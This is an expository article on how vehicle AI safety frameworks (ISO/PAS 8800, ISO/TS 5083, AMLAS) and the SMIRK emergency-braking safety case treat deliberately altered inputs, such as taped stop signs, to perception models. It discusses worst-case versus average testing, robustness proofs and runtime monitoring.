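# How ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/TS 5083 and AMLAS treat adversarial inputs to vehicle perception

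## Vehicle safety standards, cybersecurity standards and deliberately crafted inputs

ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/TS 5083 and AMLAS are frameworks for arguing that a machine-learned part of a vehicle, or an automated driving system that relies on such parts, is safe enough for the road. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024 and ISO/TS 5083 in 2025. Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS in 2021. Engineers who use any of these frameworks have to decide how to handle crafted inputs, also called adversarial inputs, which are digital or physical inputs that someone has deliberately built or altered to make a model err.

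Someone who sticks a few strips of tape on a stop sign can cause an approaching car's perception model to miss the sign, so that the car drives into the junction. A perception model is a machine-learned model that turns camera, lidar or radar data into detected objects, signs or lanes. A human driver would still recognise the taped sign and stop.

Nothing in the car is broken. The camera delivered a sharp picture, the processor carried out every calculation correctly, and the software is the version the manufacturer released. The person with the tape didn't access the car's computers either, and needed no password or cable. So it is unclear which of the carmaker's engineering processes is responsible for the problem.

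### Three processes and one sign

Carmakers divide hazards among several processes, each with its own standard. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. The cause may be a random hardware failure, such as a dead memory cell, or a systematic failure, such as a programming mistake. A team working to ISO 26262 would find no such fault behind the missed sign.

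ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022), covers cases where there is no fault, but a function is badly specified or does not perform well enough for the conditions it meets. ISO gives the inability to perceive the environment correctly as an example.

The standard that covers attacks is ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), written jointly by ISO and the engineering association SAE International. It sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electronics from the first concept to decommissioning. Its main analytical method is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), in which engineers identify possible attacks and rate their impact and feasibility.

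The introduction to ISO 21448 contains a table that assigns causes of hazardous events to standards. At least four of its rows could cover the taped sign. The table assigns "functional insufficiencies of artificial intelligence-based algorithms" to ISO 21448. It assigns effects of the vehicle's surroundings to ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and several standards on electrical interference, and its examples of surroundings include passive infrastructure, which would include a road sign. Foreseeable misuse by other road participants falls under ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, and an attack that exploits vehicle security vulnerabilities falls under ISO/SAE 21434.

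This overlap need not do any harm, since two teams can look at the same sign. But if each team reads its own row narrowly, each can leave the sign to the other in good faith. The SOTIF engineer sees a deliberate act, and ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from the scope of ISO 21448. The security engineer sees no network, no forged message and no access to the car.

The definitions in ISO/SAE 21434 allow a broader reading. The standard defines a vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker can exploit, and a weakness as a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour". A model that overlooks a road sign with tape on it plausibly has such a characteristic. But the definitions don't tell engineers to look for such cases, so a team can follow the process carefully and still consider only wireless links and diagnostic ports.

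The same ISO subcommittee for vehicle electronics (SC 32 of Technical Committee 22) prepared ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083, and it prepared ISO/SAE 21434 together with an SAE committee. The uncertainty therefore can't be explained by separate committees working without contact.

### The three frameworks and their force

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), tailors and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the parts of a vehicle that use AI, chiefly machine learning. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by hardware errors, systematic errors or "output insufficiencies" in those parts. An output insufficiency is an output that falls short of what safety requires even though nothing has broken. The analysis of vehicle-level hazards is left to the older standards or ISO/TS 5083. ISO states that AI applications vary too much, and the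 technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on process or product, so the document focuses on principles for building a separate assurance argument for each project.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes how ISO/PAS 8800, which is never used alone, combines with other safety standards in practice. An AI component that estimates battery charge needs both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262. If a function depends on cameras, lidar or radar, ISO 21448 is also required. All three safety standards therefore apply to perception models, and crafted inputs may also bring in ISO/SAE 21434.

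ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), has a wider scope. It deals with the complete automated driving system (ADS), which does the whole driving task within its operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work). The document covers level 3 systems, which may prompt a person to take over, and level 4 systems, which must work without that fallback. It addresses design, verification, validation and operation on the road. It replaces a technical report from 2020, and ISO lists "connections to cybersecurity concerns" among the main changes. An annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

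The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is free to read. It sets out a six-stage process, from scoping the safety argument to deploying the model, and provides a reusable argument pattern for each stage. A journal version followed in 2025. The guidance applies to machine-learned components in any autonomous system, with examples from cancer screening as well as cars, and focuses mainly on supervised learning done before deployment. It covers only the component, so risk targets and safety requirements for the whole system have to come from elsewhere.

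None of the three documents is law. Under ISO/IEC drafting rules, a document does not itself oblige anyone to follow it, but a statute or contract that refers to it can. The York group offer AMLAS as guidance only. The two ISO documents also rank below a full International Standard. A Technical Specification, such as ISO/TS 5083, covers a subject that is still under technical development or on which agreement is not yet possible. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS), such as ISO/PAS 8800, meets an urgent market need and can rest on the consensus of a single working group. ISO gives a PAS at most six years, so ISO/PAS 8800 must become another type of document or lapse by the end of 2030.

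ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 as due for revision. ISO 21448 has had the same status since October 2025, and the comment period on a working draft for the next ISO 26262 vocabulary closed in March 2026. Any description of how these documents handle crafted inputs therefore applies only to particular editions.

### Safety cases and binding sentences

All of this work ends in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. ISO/PAS 8800 uses the term "assurance argument" for the chain of claims, assumptions and evidence within the safety case. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and evidence is whatever supports it, such as test results, an analysis or a review.

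In an example from AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues start with the requirement that, at 50 metres from a crossing, a car's object detection must identify the pedestrians on or near it in their correct position. The neural network has no representation of a crossing, so engineers turn this into a requirement on the model's output. The box it draws around a pedestrian may exceed the smallest possible box by no more than 10% in any dimension. Engineers can measure this on a set of test images. The results support the claim that the model meets the 10% limit, which in turn supports the claim that the object detection meets the original requirement.

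Suppose the component detects stop signs instead of pedestrians. The safety case might claim that it detects them at 50 metres throughout its operating environment, and support this with twenty thousand photographs of real signs in sun, rain and dusk. The argument can be sound and well supported without covering a sign altered with tape, because the description of the environment includes weather and light but not tampering. A safety case applies only to the environment it states. Someone has to decide near the top of the argument whether that environment includes an attacker, and may fail to do so.

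The cybersecurity process has a parallel document, the cybersecurity case, which ISO/SAE define as a structured argument, with evidence, that risks are not unreasonable. A carmaker can therefore have two arguments about the same car, written by different people and based on different lists of things that might go wrong.

How much a framework demands depends on its wording. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement, which a user has to meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. ISO/IEC rules reserve "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as laws of nature. Normative text can contain requirements. Informative text explains or suggests, and a user can in principle ignore it and still claim conformity. AMLAS also uses "shall" for required elements, and its passages labelled as notes or examples only clarify, but no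 certificate depends on meeting its requirements.

Much of the material on AI in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 is informative. ISO labels all eight annexes of ISO/PAS 8800 informative, including those that give an example structure for an assurance argument, details on safety-related properties and a collection of protective measures. It gives the same label to every annex of ISO/TS 5083, including the one on AI, and the main clauses of ISO/TS 5083 separate "requirements and recommendations" from "example solutions". A sentence about adversarial inputs may therefore be advice in one place and a condition of conformity in another, so readers need to know where a quoted sentence appears to tell which it is.

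ISO/IEC drafting rules allow only objectively verifiable requirements and exclude phrases such as "sufficiently strong". A requirement that perception models be sufficiently robust to attack would break these rules. A committee that wants to bind carmakers has to either set a measurable criterion, which would be hard to agree on for physical attacks, or require work that an assessor can confirm was done, such as an analysis, a test or an argument. The second option seems much easier, and it fits the project-by-project approach of ISO/PAS 8800, although ISO attributes that approach to the variety and pace of AI.

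This is hard to check because ISO sells both texts, at 227 Swiss francs each, and its free previews contain only the contents list, foreword and introduction. The previews are in ISO's own words, while a research paper that describes a clause gives its writers' reading of it. That reading may be good evidence, especially if the writers sat on the committee, but it is secondhand. A contents list can't establish that a topic is missing, since a section headed "Methods for testing the AI component" could include three pages on attacks or none.

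### Average and worst-case performance

Two formulas separate what ordinary testing measures from what an attacker exploits. Write *f* for the model, *x* for an input such as a camera image, *y* for the correct answer, and *L* for the loss, a number that grows with the seriousness of the error. Let *D* be the distribution of inputs and answers that the car meets. Average performance is the expected loss over that distribution:

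$$R_{\text{avg}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

Engineers estimate it by collecting a representative sample and taking the mean. For worst-case performance, let *A(x)* be the set of altered versions of *x* that an adversary is allowed to produce, for instance every way of covering up to a tenth of the sign's face with tape. The adversary picks the worst of them for each input:

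$$R_{\text{worst}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

The correct answer *y* stays the same after the alteration, since a person still sees a stop sign. If the allowed alterations include leaving the input unchanged, the worst-case loss is at least as large as the average loss, so a low worst-case loss guarantees a low average loss.

The reverse does not hold, because an average weights each input by how often it occurs. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to place the tape and only one makes the model miss the sign. A tester who places tape at random should expect a failure rate of 0.01%, and has only about a one in ten chance of hitting the bad placement in a thousand trials. An attacker who can search for that placement, perhaps on a copy of the same model, needs to find it only once and can then use it on every such sign. If a missed sign counts as a loss of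 1, the expected loss is 0.0001 for the random tester and 1 for the attacker.

Adding altered signs to the test data is of limited help. If one sign in a hundred in the test set carries adversarial tape, a model that misses all of those and finds all the others still scores 99%. Reporting the taped signs separately fixes this, but the test set still contains only attacks that somebody thought of earlier, perhaps against an older model. A new attacker can choose an attack after seeing the new model.

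The worst-case formula is also hard to apply. A test team cannot try every member of *A(x)* in the physical world, so it misses some attacks and measures only a lower limit on the true worst-case loss. The result also depends heavily on the choice of *A(x)*. Testing only invisible changes to pixels gives little information about tape on a sign, and every model fails if *A(x)* includes covering the whole sign.

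The formula ignores how often anyone attacks a sign. A safety engineer might reasonably object to this, because safety targets are often rates, such as crashes per hour, and an event that almost never happens adds almost nothing to a rate. But attacks have no stable frequency to put in the formula. One published recipe can make a rare prank common overnight, while rain and glare can't become common that suddenly. ISO/SAE avoid the problem by expressing cybersecurity risk in terms of impact and how easily an attack can be carried out, which is closer to the second formula than to the first but matches neither.

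### Three treatments and four questions

A framework can require the carmaker to claim in its safety case that crafted inputs, such as altered signs, do not make the vehicle unreasonably dangerous, and to support that claim. Much of the support might come from outside the model, for example from a map that records stop signs or a planner that slows down at every junction.

The safety team can also pass the problem to the cybersecurity team working under ISO/SAE 21434, whose members are used to thinking about attackers, and rely on their result. This works only if the security team accepts the problem and reports its findings in a form that the safety case can use, because it may judge a risk tolerable for reasons that have little to do with the claim the safety team needs to support.

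The framework can also treat a crafted input as distribution shift, which is any difference between the inputs met in operation and those used to train and test the model. The taped sign is then treated like a muddy or faded one, and the remedy is more varied data and more tests with disturbed inputs. Skoglund and colleagues similarly describe robustness as safe operation under "expected variations and disturbances", and test their battery component with systematically perturbed sensor readings. This approach is sensible for natural variation, meaning differences that nobody designed to cause errors, such as rain, glare, dirt or sensor noise, but for an attack it replaces the second formula with the first. A framework can combine these treatments, and different passages of the same document may point to different ones.

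Four questions make the frameworks comparable:

1. Does a binding sentence name malicious inputs? A "shall" about robustness in general is weaker, because a carmaker can meet it with tests for fog and noise.
2. Which activity receives them? It may be the work on the model's requirements, its data, its testing, the SOTIF analysis or the TARA. If the framework names none, the taped sign has no owner.
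3. What evidence does the framework demand? A record that somebody considered attacks is cheap. Results from a determined attempt to fool the model on a test track are expensive, and they support a much stronger claim.
4. Does the claim range over a distribution or over an attacker's choices? The test method alone does not settle this. Skoglund and colleagues list noise patterns and gradient-based search side by side as ways to test AI systems. Random noise samples a distribution, while gradient-based search uses the model's own internals to steer towards inputs on which it fails, much as an attacker would. Yet a carmaker can run the search and still report only a mean error rate, and that figure supports a claim about the average.

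## Robustness and adversarial behaviour in the 2021 AMLAS guidance

Hawkins and colleagues explicitly mention adversaries in only one sentence of their AMLAS instructions, in the last of the six stages, which covers deployment. Much of the earlier wording is broad enough to cover a stop sign deliberately altered with tape, but a developer could read it narrowly and still comply with the guidance.

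### The six stages and their argument patterns

In Stage 1 the team works out which of the whole vehicle's safety requirements the machine-learned component has to meet. In Stage 2 it turns these into requirements on the model's output, such as the 10% limit on the box around a pedestrian. In Stage 3 it produces three sets of data: one for development, one for the developers' own tests, and one that the developers never see. In Stage 4 the developers train candidate models and choose one. Stage 5 is a more independent check of that model, using the hidden data, mathematical proof or both. In Stage 6 the team puts the model into the vehicle, tests the result and plans for the model's errors. If a problem appears late, the team may have to return to an earlier stage.

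Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a diagram of claims and evidence with blanks for the project's details. Labels starting with G mark claims and those starting with J mark justifications, so G6.6 is a claim in the Stage 6 pattern. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to pedestrian emergency braking, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from the whole process.

The top claim of the first pattern, G1.1, is that the component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment. AMLAS requires the team to describe that environment but leaves open whether it includes people who tamper with signs. The claim also rests on an explicit assumption that the vehicle's own safety process has identified the requirements correctly. If nobody in that process considered tampering, the component's safety case has the same gap, and a reviewer would have to read the vehicle's safety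 case to find it.

The York group later published SACE, a method for complete systems. According to *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), it has eight stages and identifies safety requirements by analysing the system in its environment. AMLAS can address attacks through these requirements if the analysis includes an attacker.

### What counts as robustness

The main obligation in Stage 2 is that the model's safety requirements "shall always include" requirements for performance and robustness. In Note 8, Hawkins and colleagues define robustness as the model's ability to perform well on inputs that are "different but similar" to the training data. The definition covers environmental uncertainty, such as flooded roads, and system-level variability, such as sensor failure.

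A taped stop sign fits this definition quite well. It differs from the signs in the training data, any driver would call it similar to them, and the tape is part of the environment. But a team can also satisfy the definition by writing requirements for flooded roads and failing sensors, without ever considering taped signs.

The definition comes from Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), whose survey *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* discusses attacks much more explicitly. They divide the inputs a model might receive into several sets. The operational domain contains inputs expected in normal use, such as images taken with a fly on the camera lens. The failure domain contains inputs the model may receive when another part of the system breaks, such as images taken through a cracked lens. The adversarial domain contains inputs it may receive when someone attacks it.

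The two headings in Note 8 correspond closely to the operational and failure domains, but nothing in the note corresponds to the adversarial domain. Calinescu and Paterson also worked on AMLAS, so the York group knew the distinction. They may have thought that attacks belonged in the security process, or that it was unwise to require something nobody knew how to deliver. Ashmore and colleagues list coverage of the adversarial domain as an open problem.

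Note 11 suggests that teams consider how inputs can vary, and one of its headings covers variation based on knowledge of the technology and its "inherent failure modes". Neural networks are well known to fail on crafted inputs, so an engineer could reasonably include tape on a road sign under this heading. Like all the notes, though, Note 11 is only advice.

### Whether an altered sign passes Note 7

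AMLAS aims to keep the list of safety requirements short. Under Note 7, a security requirement should be included only if the behaviour it captures influences "the safety criticality of the ML output".

A security engineer might propose that the model shall detect a stop sign at 50 metres with up to a tenth of its face covered, wherever the covering is. On any ordinary reading, this meets the condition that a requirement must influence how critical the model's output is, because the car may drive into the junction if the model misses the sign. An overly literal reading would exclude the proposal on the grounds that detecting a stop sign is equally critical with or without tape on it. But that reading would also exclude requirements about rain, and AMLAS contains many requirements of that sort.

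Other security requirements fit Note 7 even less well. A rule that outsiders must not be able to copy the model has no direct effect on any output, so a team that applied Note 7 strictly would probably leave it out. Yet a copy would help an attacker work out where to put tape to fool the model.

AMLAS also says, in Note 1, that teams should take account of redundancy in the vehicle's design, which can reduce the burden on the model. If a map gives the car the position of every permanent stop sign, missing one is less dangerous and the requirement can be weaker. This does not apply to temporary signs at roadworks, which would not be on the map.

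Note 7 therefore allows a team to include a requirement covering altered signs, but does not oblige anyone to propose one. The main text imposes a stronger obligation, because requirements "shall be defined to control the risk" of the component's identified contributions to hazards. If the hazard analysis lists "fails to detect a stop sign" without restricting the cause, that includes failures caused by tape on the sign, and the team has to address them in some way.

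Hawkins and colleagues also point out that some errors are more serious than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30. With natural variation, a team can estimate how often each confusion occurs and weigh it accordingly, but an attacker who wanted to cause a crash would try to make the system read the sign as 70.

### Coverage in the data and the tests

An example in Stage 3 shows how thorough a team could be without considering attacks. The component sorts road signs into 43 classes. The team distinguishes seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, from nothing hidden to 70% hidden. That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, and the team looks for any with no examples, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning.

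Taped signs fit in this grid because tape hides part of the sign, but the grid records how much of the sign is hidden, not which part. A photograph of a stop sign with a leaf covering a tenth of its face therefore fills the cell, even though the one placement of tape that defeats the model belongs to the same cell and nobody has tested it.

The same limit applies in Stage 5, where the evidence must demonstrate coverage of the dimensions of variability, and their combinations, that are relevant to the safety requirements. The team must also carry out at least one verification activity for every requirement. A Stage 2 requirement about tape in any position must therefore be checked, but if Stage 2 produced only requirements about weather and light, the Stage 5 results can be complete without including any attack.

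Some of the advice on testing does come close to an attacker's way of thinking. Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect the verification data to test models "to breaking point" and look for realistic ways they may fail. A team that followed this advice closely might well test an attack that uses tape. But the advice also directs them to difficult conditions within the operating domain. The example is a car that uses high beam in fog and rain on an icy road while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side, which is an unlucky combination of ordinary conditions and not a deliberate attack.

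Another example concerns a network that predicts stopping distance. Testers try it at evenly spaced values of temperature, humidity and precipitation, and it behaves safely at all but three points. AMLAS suggests gathering more data around those three. This is a sensible response to failures the tests have found, but an attacker can look for others between the test points.

### Pointwise robustness

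Formal verification, which Stage 5 permits as an alternative or addition to testing, can cover a worst case instead of a sample. The property that researchers most often prove is pointwise robustness, also called local robustness. Take one image *x*, written as a list of pixel values, and let *f(x)* be the class that the model gives it. The model is robust at *x* up to a bound ε if

$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ such that } \max_i |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon$$

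Under this condition, the class stays the same if each pixel of *x* changes by at most ε, in any pattern. The permitted images form a box around *x*.

No computer could try all of these images one by one. Ashmore and colleagues describe two methods that avoid this. One uses a solver that treats the network as a system of constraints and searches for an image in the box that gets a different class. The solver may prove that there is none, in which case the property holds, or find one that the team can study as a counterexample. The other method, abstract interpretation, calculates a region that contains every output the network can produce from images in the box, and usually some outputs it can't. If the class is the same throughout that region, the property holds. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

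In Note 35, Hawkins and colleagues take a bound of 0.06 and comment that the user learns little from it about rain. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this bound allows only a slight change in brightness, about 15 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A streak of rain can turn a dark pixel bright, a change of perhaps 0.5, so many rainy images exceed the bound and the proof doesn't cover them. Many of the images it does cover have faint speckled patterns that no weather produces. The proof also applies to a single photograph, so each new photograph needs its own. In Example 36, they say more generally that a bound becomes meaningful only when someone translates it into terms that matter in use, such as steering angles.

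In one respect, the bound is more informative about an attacker than about rain. The property holds for every image in the box, so an attacker who can add only faint noise to that particular image cannot change its class, even with great skill or a stolen copy of the model. The bound therefore describes worst-case performance, with the box as the set *A(x)* of permitted alterations.

Tape, however, is not faint. Black tape on white lettering might change a pixel by 0.8, more than ten times the bound, but only in a small part of the image. The relevant set would be something like

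$$A(x)=\{x' : x' \text{ equals } x \text{ except within strips covering at most a tenth of the sign}\}$$

where the pixels inside the strips can take any value. This set does not contain the box, and the box does not contain this set, so a proof for one does not carry over to the other. Each frame that the camera records as the car approaches is also a new *x*. And someone who can adjust pixels by exactly 0.06 has probably broken into the camera's data stream, in which case they could simply replace the picture. The bound is therefore most informative about an attacker who has little in common with the person holding the tape.

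AMLAS guards against misuse of such proofs. The properties a team proves "shall be a sufficient representation" of the safety requirements in the defined environment, and the team must document why they are sufficient. A reviewer should therefore reject a proof for a box of 0.06 as evidence about tape.

Other methods in the guidance are closer to the case of an altered sign. DeepSafe checks targeted robustness, meaning that no input in a given region receives one particular wrong label. The York group illustrate it with turn advice for an unmanned aircraft, but the same idea could rule out reading a 40 sign as 70 within such a region. They also describe tests that apply increasing amounts of blur to imitate dirt on a lens. A test team could similarly vary the size and position of a strip of tape. Ashmore and colleagues describe semantic adversarial deep learning, which changes inputs in ways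 that make sense in the setting and then checks whether the model's error would make the whole system fail. This technique seems the best match for an altered sign, but AMLAS does not require it.

### Activity 15 and the erroneous behaviour log

AMLAS first mentions adversarial behaviour in Activity 15, which covers connecting the model to the vehicle's sensors and other systems. Integration "shall consider erroneous inputs to the model", and AMLAS lists noise and uncertainties in other components, the complexity of the operating environment, and "adversarial behaviours" as possible sources. The team must then document these inputs in the erroneous behaviour log.

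Strictly, the binding text applies to erroneous inputs, and adversarial behaviour is only one possible cause of them. But the requirement to document comes directly after the list of causes, so a log that left out adversarial behaviour without explanation would be hard to defend.

A taped sign is less obviously an erroneous input, because the camera delivers an accurate picture of a sign with tape on it. The explanation of claim G6.6 also directs the argument to erroneous inputs "from the rest of the system", which sounds more like a broken sensor or a forged message. But the picture does reach the model from the rest of the system, through the camera. G6.6 also covers erroneous outputs from the model itself, and a missed stop sign is an erroneous output whatever caused it.

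The paragraph in the AMLAS guidance that introduces the deployment argument instead lists the inputs and output of the verification argument, apparently copied from the previous stage. It would therefore be unwise to read much into the guidance's choice of individual words.

The log is the context for G6.6, the claim that the system's design keeps the safety requirements satisfied throughout operation. The developer must show that the predicted erroneous behaviour will not lead to a violation of these requirements, and must justify in J6.2 that the list of such behaviour is sufficient. Two claims support G6.6. G6.8 is that the design provides sufficient monitoring of erroneous inputs, outputs and assumptions, and G6.9 is that the system responds to them acceptably.

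If the log contains the entry "tape on stop sign, sign not detected", the developer needs a monitor that detects the problem in order to satisfy G6.8. Hawkins and colleagues suggest statistical checks that inputs resemble the training data, and in some cases a confidence value from the model. Neither is reliable against an attacker. A taped sign may look much like the training data, and Ashmore and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as ones that models misclassify confidently. They also report that most methods for detecting distribution shift need many inputs, whereas a car approaches a given junction once. When the model misses a sign, there is also no detection whose confidence the monitor could check.

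For G6.9, AMLAS gives the example of a pedestrian detector that cannot reach its required accuracy of 80% on every frame, so the system takes the majority result from a series of frames. If the detector were right 80% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority of five frames would be right about 94% of the time. But tape on a sign stays there from frame to frame, and if it defeats the model in every frame, the majority is wrong however many frames the system uses. In another example, the system ignores the brief disappearance of a pedestrian it has already detected. This also fails if the tape works from the first frame, because the system has no earlier detection to rely on.

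Measures that don't depend on the same camera image are more promising. The York group mentions redundancy and safe degraded operation. A map that records the stop sign could support both claims, because a disagreement between the map and the camera would reveal the problem and the car could still stop.

A developer who follows Stage 6 properly therefore has quite a lot of evidence, but AMLAS gives little guidance on attackers. It contains no attacker model, which would describe what an attacker can access, what they know and what resources they have. Without one, *A(x)* is undefined, and two teams could log "adversarial behaviour" and mean entirely different things.

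Activity 16 requires tests of the integrated system in operational scenarios. The examples for a self-driving car are changing lanes on a motorway, navigating a roundabout and stopping at a red light. A team may add an attack, such as a tampered sign, but doesn't have to. This also weakens the log of predicted erroneous outputs, because the team must base its predictions on earlier testing and verification. If those included no attacks, the adversarial entries are guesswork.

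AMLAS sets no threshold for G6.8, which requires "sufficient" monitoring, or for G6.9, which requires an "acceptable" response. Risk targets always come from outside AMLAS, but it does give example figures for ordinary performance, such as 93% accuracy in detecting people, and none for attacks. The deployment pattern also names no specific document as evidence for G6.8 or G6.9, although the verification pattern does so for its main claims.

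### An argument about attacks or a record of predictions

These provisions can be read as requiring a vehicle-level argument that attacks will not make the vehicle unsafe. The team must consider adversarial inputs and log them, the contents of the log feed into G6.6, and any omission is open to review under J6.2. On a more sceptical reading, AMLAS requires only a record of the errors that the team happened to predict. "Consider" is a weak requirement, the separate description of the log mentions only erroneous outputs, and the system has to remain safe only when predicted errors occur.

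The first reading is closer to the text. A record alone cannot be enough, because the developer has to show that the system tolerates what is in it. But the sceptic is right that a team could write "vandalised signs, covered by map data" after a short meeting and build a formally complete argument on it. Whether that is acceptable depends on J6.2, and so on a reviewer who knows enough about attacks to ask how the team arrived at its list. AMLAS treats crafted inputs as natural variation or leaves them out until Stage 6, and then requires an argument whose content it barely specifies.

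For further guidance on deployment, Hawkins and colleagues refer readers to the 2019 survey and to a set of objectives from the Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network of safety engineers. In the 2022 edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, objective ARC1-4 is "Adversarial attempts to disrupt the computation are tolerated" (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022). Separate objectives cover failed sensors and unfamiliar inputs, so a team could not meet ARC1-4 with tests for fog. The Club expects users to provide evidence that they have met the objectives.

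The same document briefly compares the Club's objectives with AMLAS to check that they cover its topics. The working group cites ARC1-4 under Stage 1, where the team defines the scope of the safety work. Considering the attacker there would be much better than doing so in Stage 6, since the team could then base requirements, data and tests on that scope. The comparison shows where experienced safety engineers would consider the attacker, but it doesn't make this an AMLAS requirement. A carmaker could adopt ARC1-4 alongside AMLAS to close part of the gap, although it would still have to set limits on the attack, such as how much tape the attacker can use.

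## The SMIRK safety case for pedestrian emergency braking

SMIRK is an automatic emergency brake that runs only in a driving simulator. Its developers used AMLAS to write a complete safety case for the part that recognises pedestrians, and published it with the code, the trained model and the data. They left attacks out of the safety case, on the grounds that ISO 21448 excludes them.

Markus Borg and nine colleagues from a Swedish research institute and four engineering companies present the safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They believe it is the first full application of AMLAS by people outside the York group. SMIRK is a level 1 system, so it only assists with braking and the driver remains responsible for the car.

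### How SMIRK decides to brake

When the radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a small version of a widely used object detector. If YOLOv5s finds a pedestrian with a confidence above 0.448, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. A set of rules then checks for implausible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If the combined result is convincing enough, SMIRK brakes at full power.

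The anomaly detector is meant to prevent "ghost braking", or braking for something that is not a pedestrian. The team's hazard analysis lists two hazards, ghost braking and missed pedestrians. A missed pedestrian is more severe, but the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do almost nothing about sudden full braking.

The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image to 1,024 numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds images like those in its training data well and others badly. If $x_i$ are the $n$ pixel values that go in and $\hat{x}_i$ the rebuilt values, SMIRK rejects the input when

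$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2>0.004$$

Once the detector rejects an object, SMIRK permanently ignores that object. The team switched the detector off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably distinguish pedestrians from cylinders.

### Requirements and test results

SMIRK's developers kept its operational design domain minimal. The vehicle drives on a single-lane country road in clear daytime weather, at up to 70 km/h, with clean sensors and no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

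All the images come from the simulator, which offered eight human figures. The team used three for training, two for the developers' own tests and three for independent verification. The verification figures were a businesswoman, a boy and a male road worker. The verification set has 208,884 images, of which 202,712 contain a pedestrian. Each figure appears in 616 scripted scenarios recorded at ten frames a second, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the set provides fewer independent tests than images.

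The table shows the four main performance requirements and the results on the verification data, which included 158,066 images within 80 metres and 92,592 within 50 metres.

| Requirement | Limit | Model alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
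| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The model must also place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position and process at least ten images a second. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, and the slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds to process.

The team concludes that SMIRK meets every requirement, but the last row of the table is doubtful. The requirement is that 99% of sequences must be free of repeated misses, so at most 1% may fail. The team reports the results against a limit of 3% and counts 2.3% as a pass.

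The model alone exceeds the limit on false detections, so the safety case depends on the anomaly detector. But the detector raises the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 misses it adds over the whole verification set, 2,546 are images of the road worker, presumably because his clothes looked least like the suits and casual wear in the training data. A difference in appearance can therefore make SMIRK discard a real pedestrian even without an attacker.

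The team also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with plain shapes such as cones and cubes, then repeated them with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings. SMIRK never braked for a shape. In the original 25 pedestrian scenarios, it braked at the first opportunity every time but still hit the pedestrian in two, where the person started only 15 or 20 metres away.

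The team also wrote four robustness requirements, all for pedestrians within 50 metres. The model must "perform as required in all situations Ego may encounter within the defined ODD", where Ego is the car and ODD the operational design domain. It must also identify pedestrians regardless of their upright pose, size and appearance. These requirements have no numerical limits of their own. The team checks them by comparing results for groups such as running pedestrians and children.

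The requirement about appearance, read literally, covers a person wearing a jacket with a pattern designed to fool the model. But the team introduces all four requirements as protection against "expected variations in input", and limits the operational design domain to the kinds of people in the simulator's catalogue. AMLAS permits this narrow reading of robustness. The evidence for "irrespective of appearance" comes from three figures, all in ordinary clothes.

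### Where the safety case deals with attacks

The team mentions attacks in three places. In the background section, it notes that ISO 21448 excludes them and says "thus we do not discuss any security concerns in this paper". In the system description, it gives security a low priority for the same reason. In the conclusion, it says there are good reasons to engineer safety and security together, and it plans to use SMIRK in studies of adversarial attacks.

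Of these statements, only the low priority for security is part of the safety argument. It appears in the system description, which AMLAS requires in Stage 1 and includes in the context for the top claim, G1.1. The exclusion therefore qualifies that claim. But the security priority is one line in a list of ten quality priorities, so an assessor could easily overlook it.

The argument also assumes that the requirements it starts from are correct (A1.1). The team says that these requirements come from the work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, neither of which covers attacks. RISE, the institute where Borg works, describes the safety case in the public repository as limited to the new problems that machine learning brings, and assumes that everything around it complies with ISO 26262. Neither assumption makes a security team responsible for attacks.

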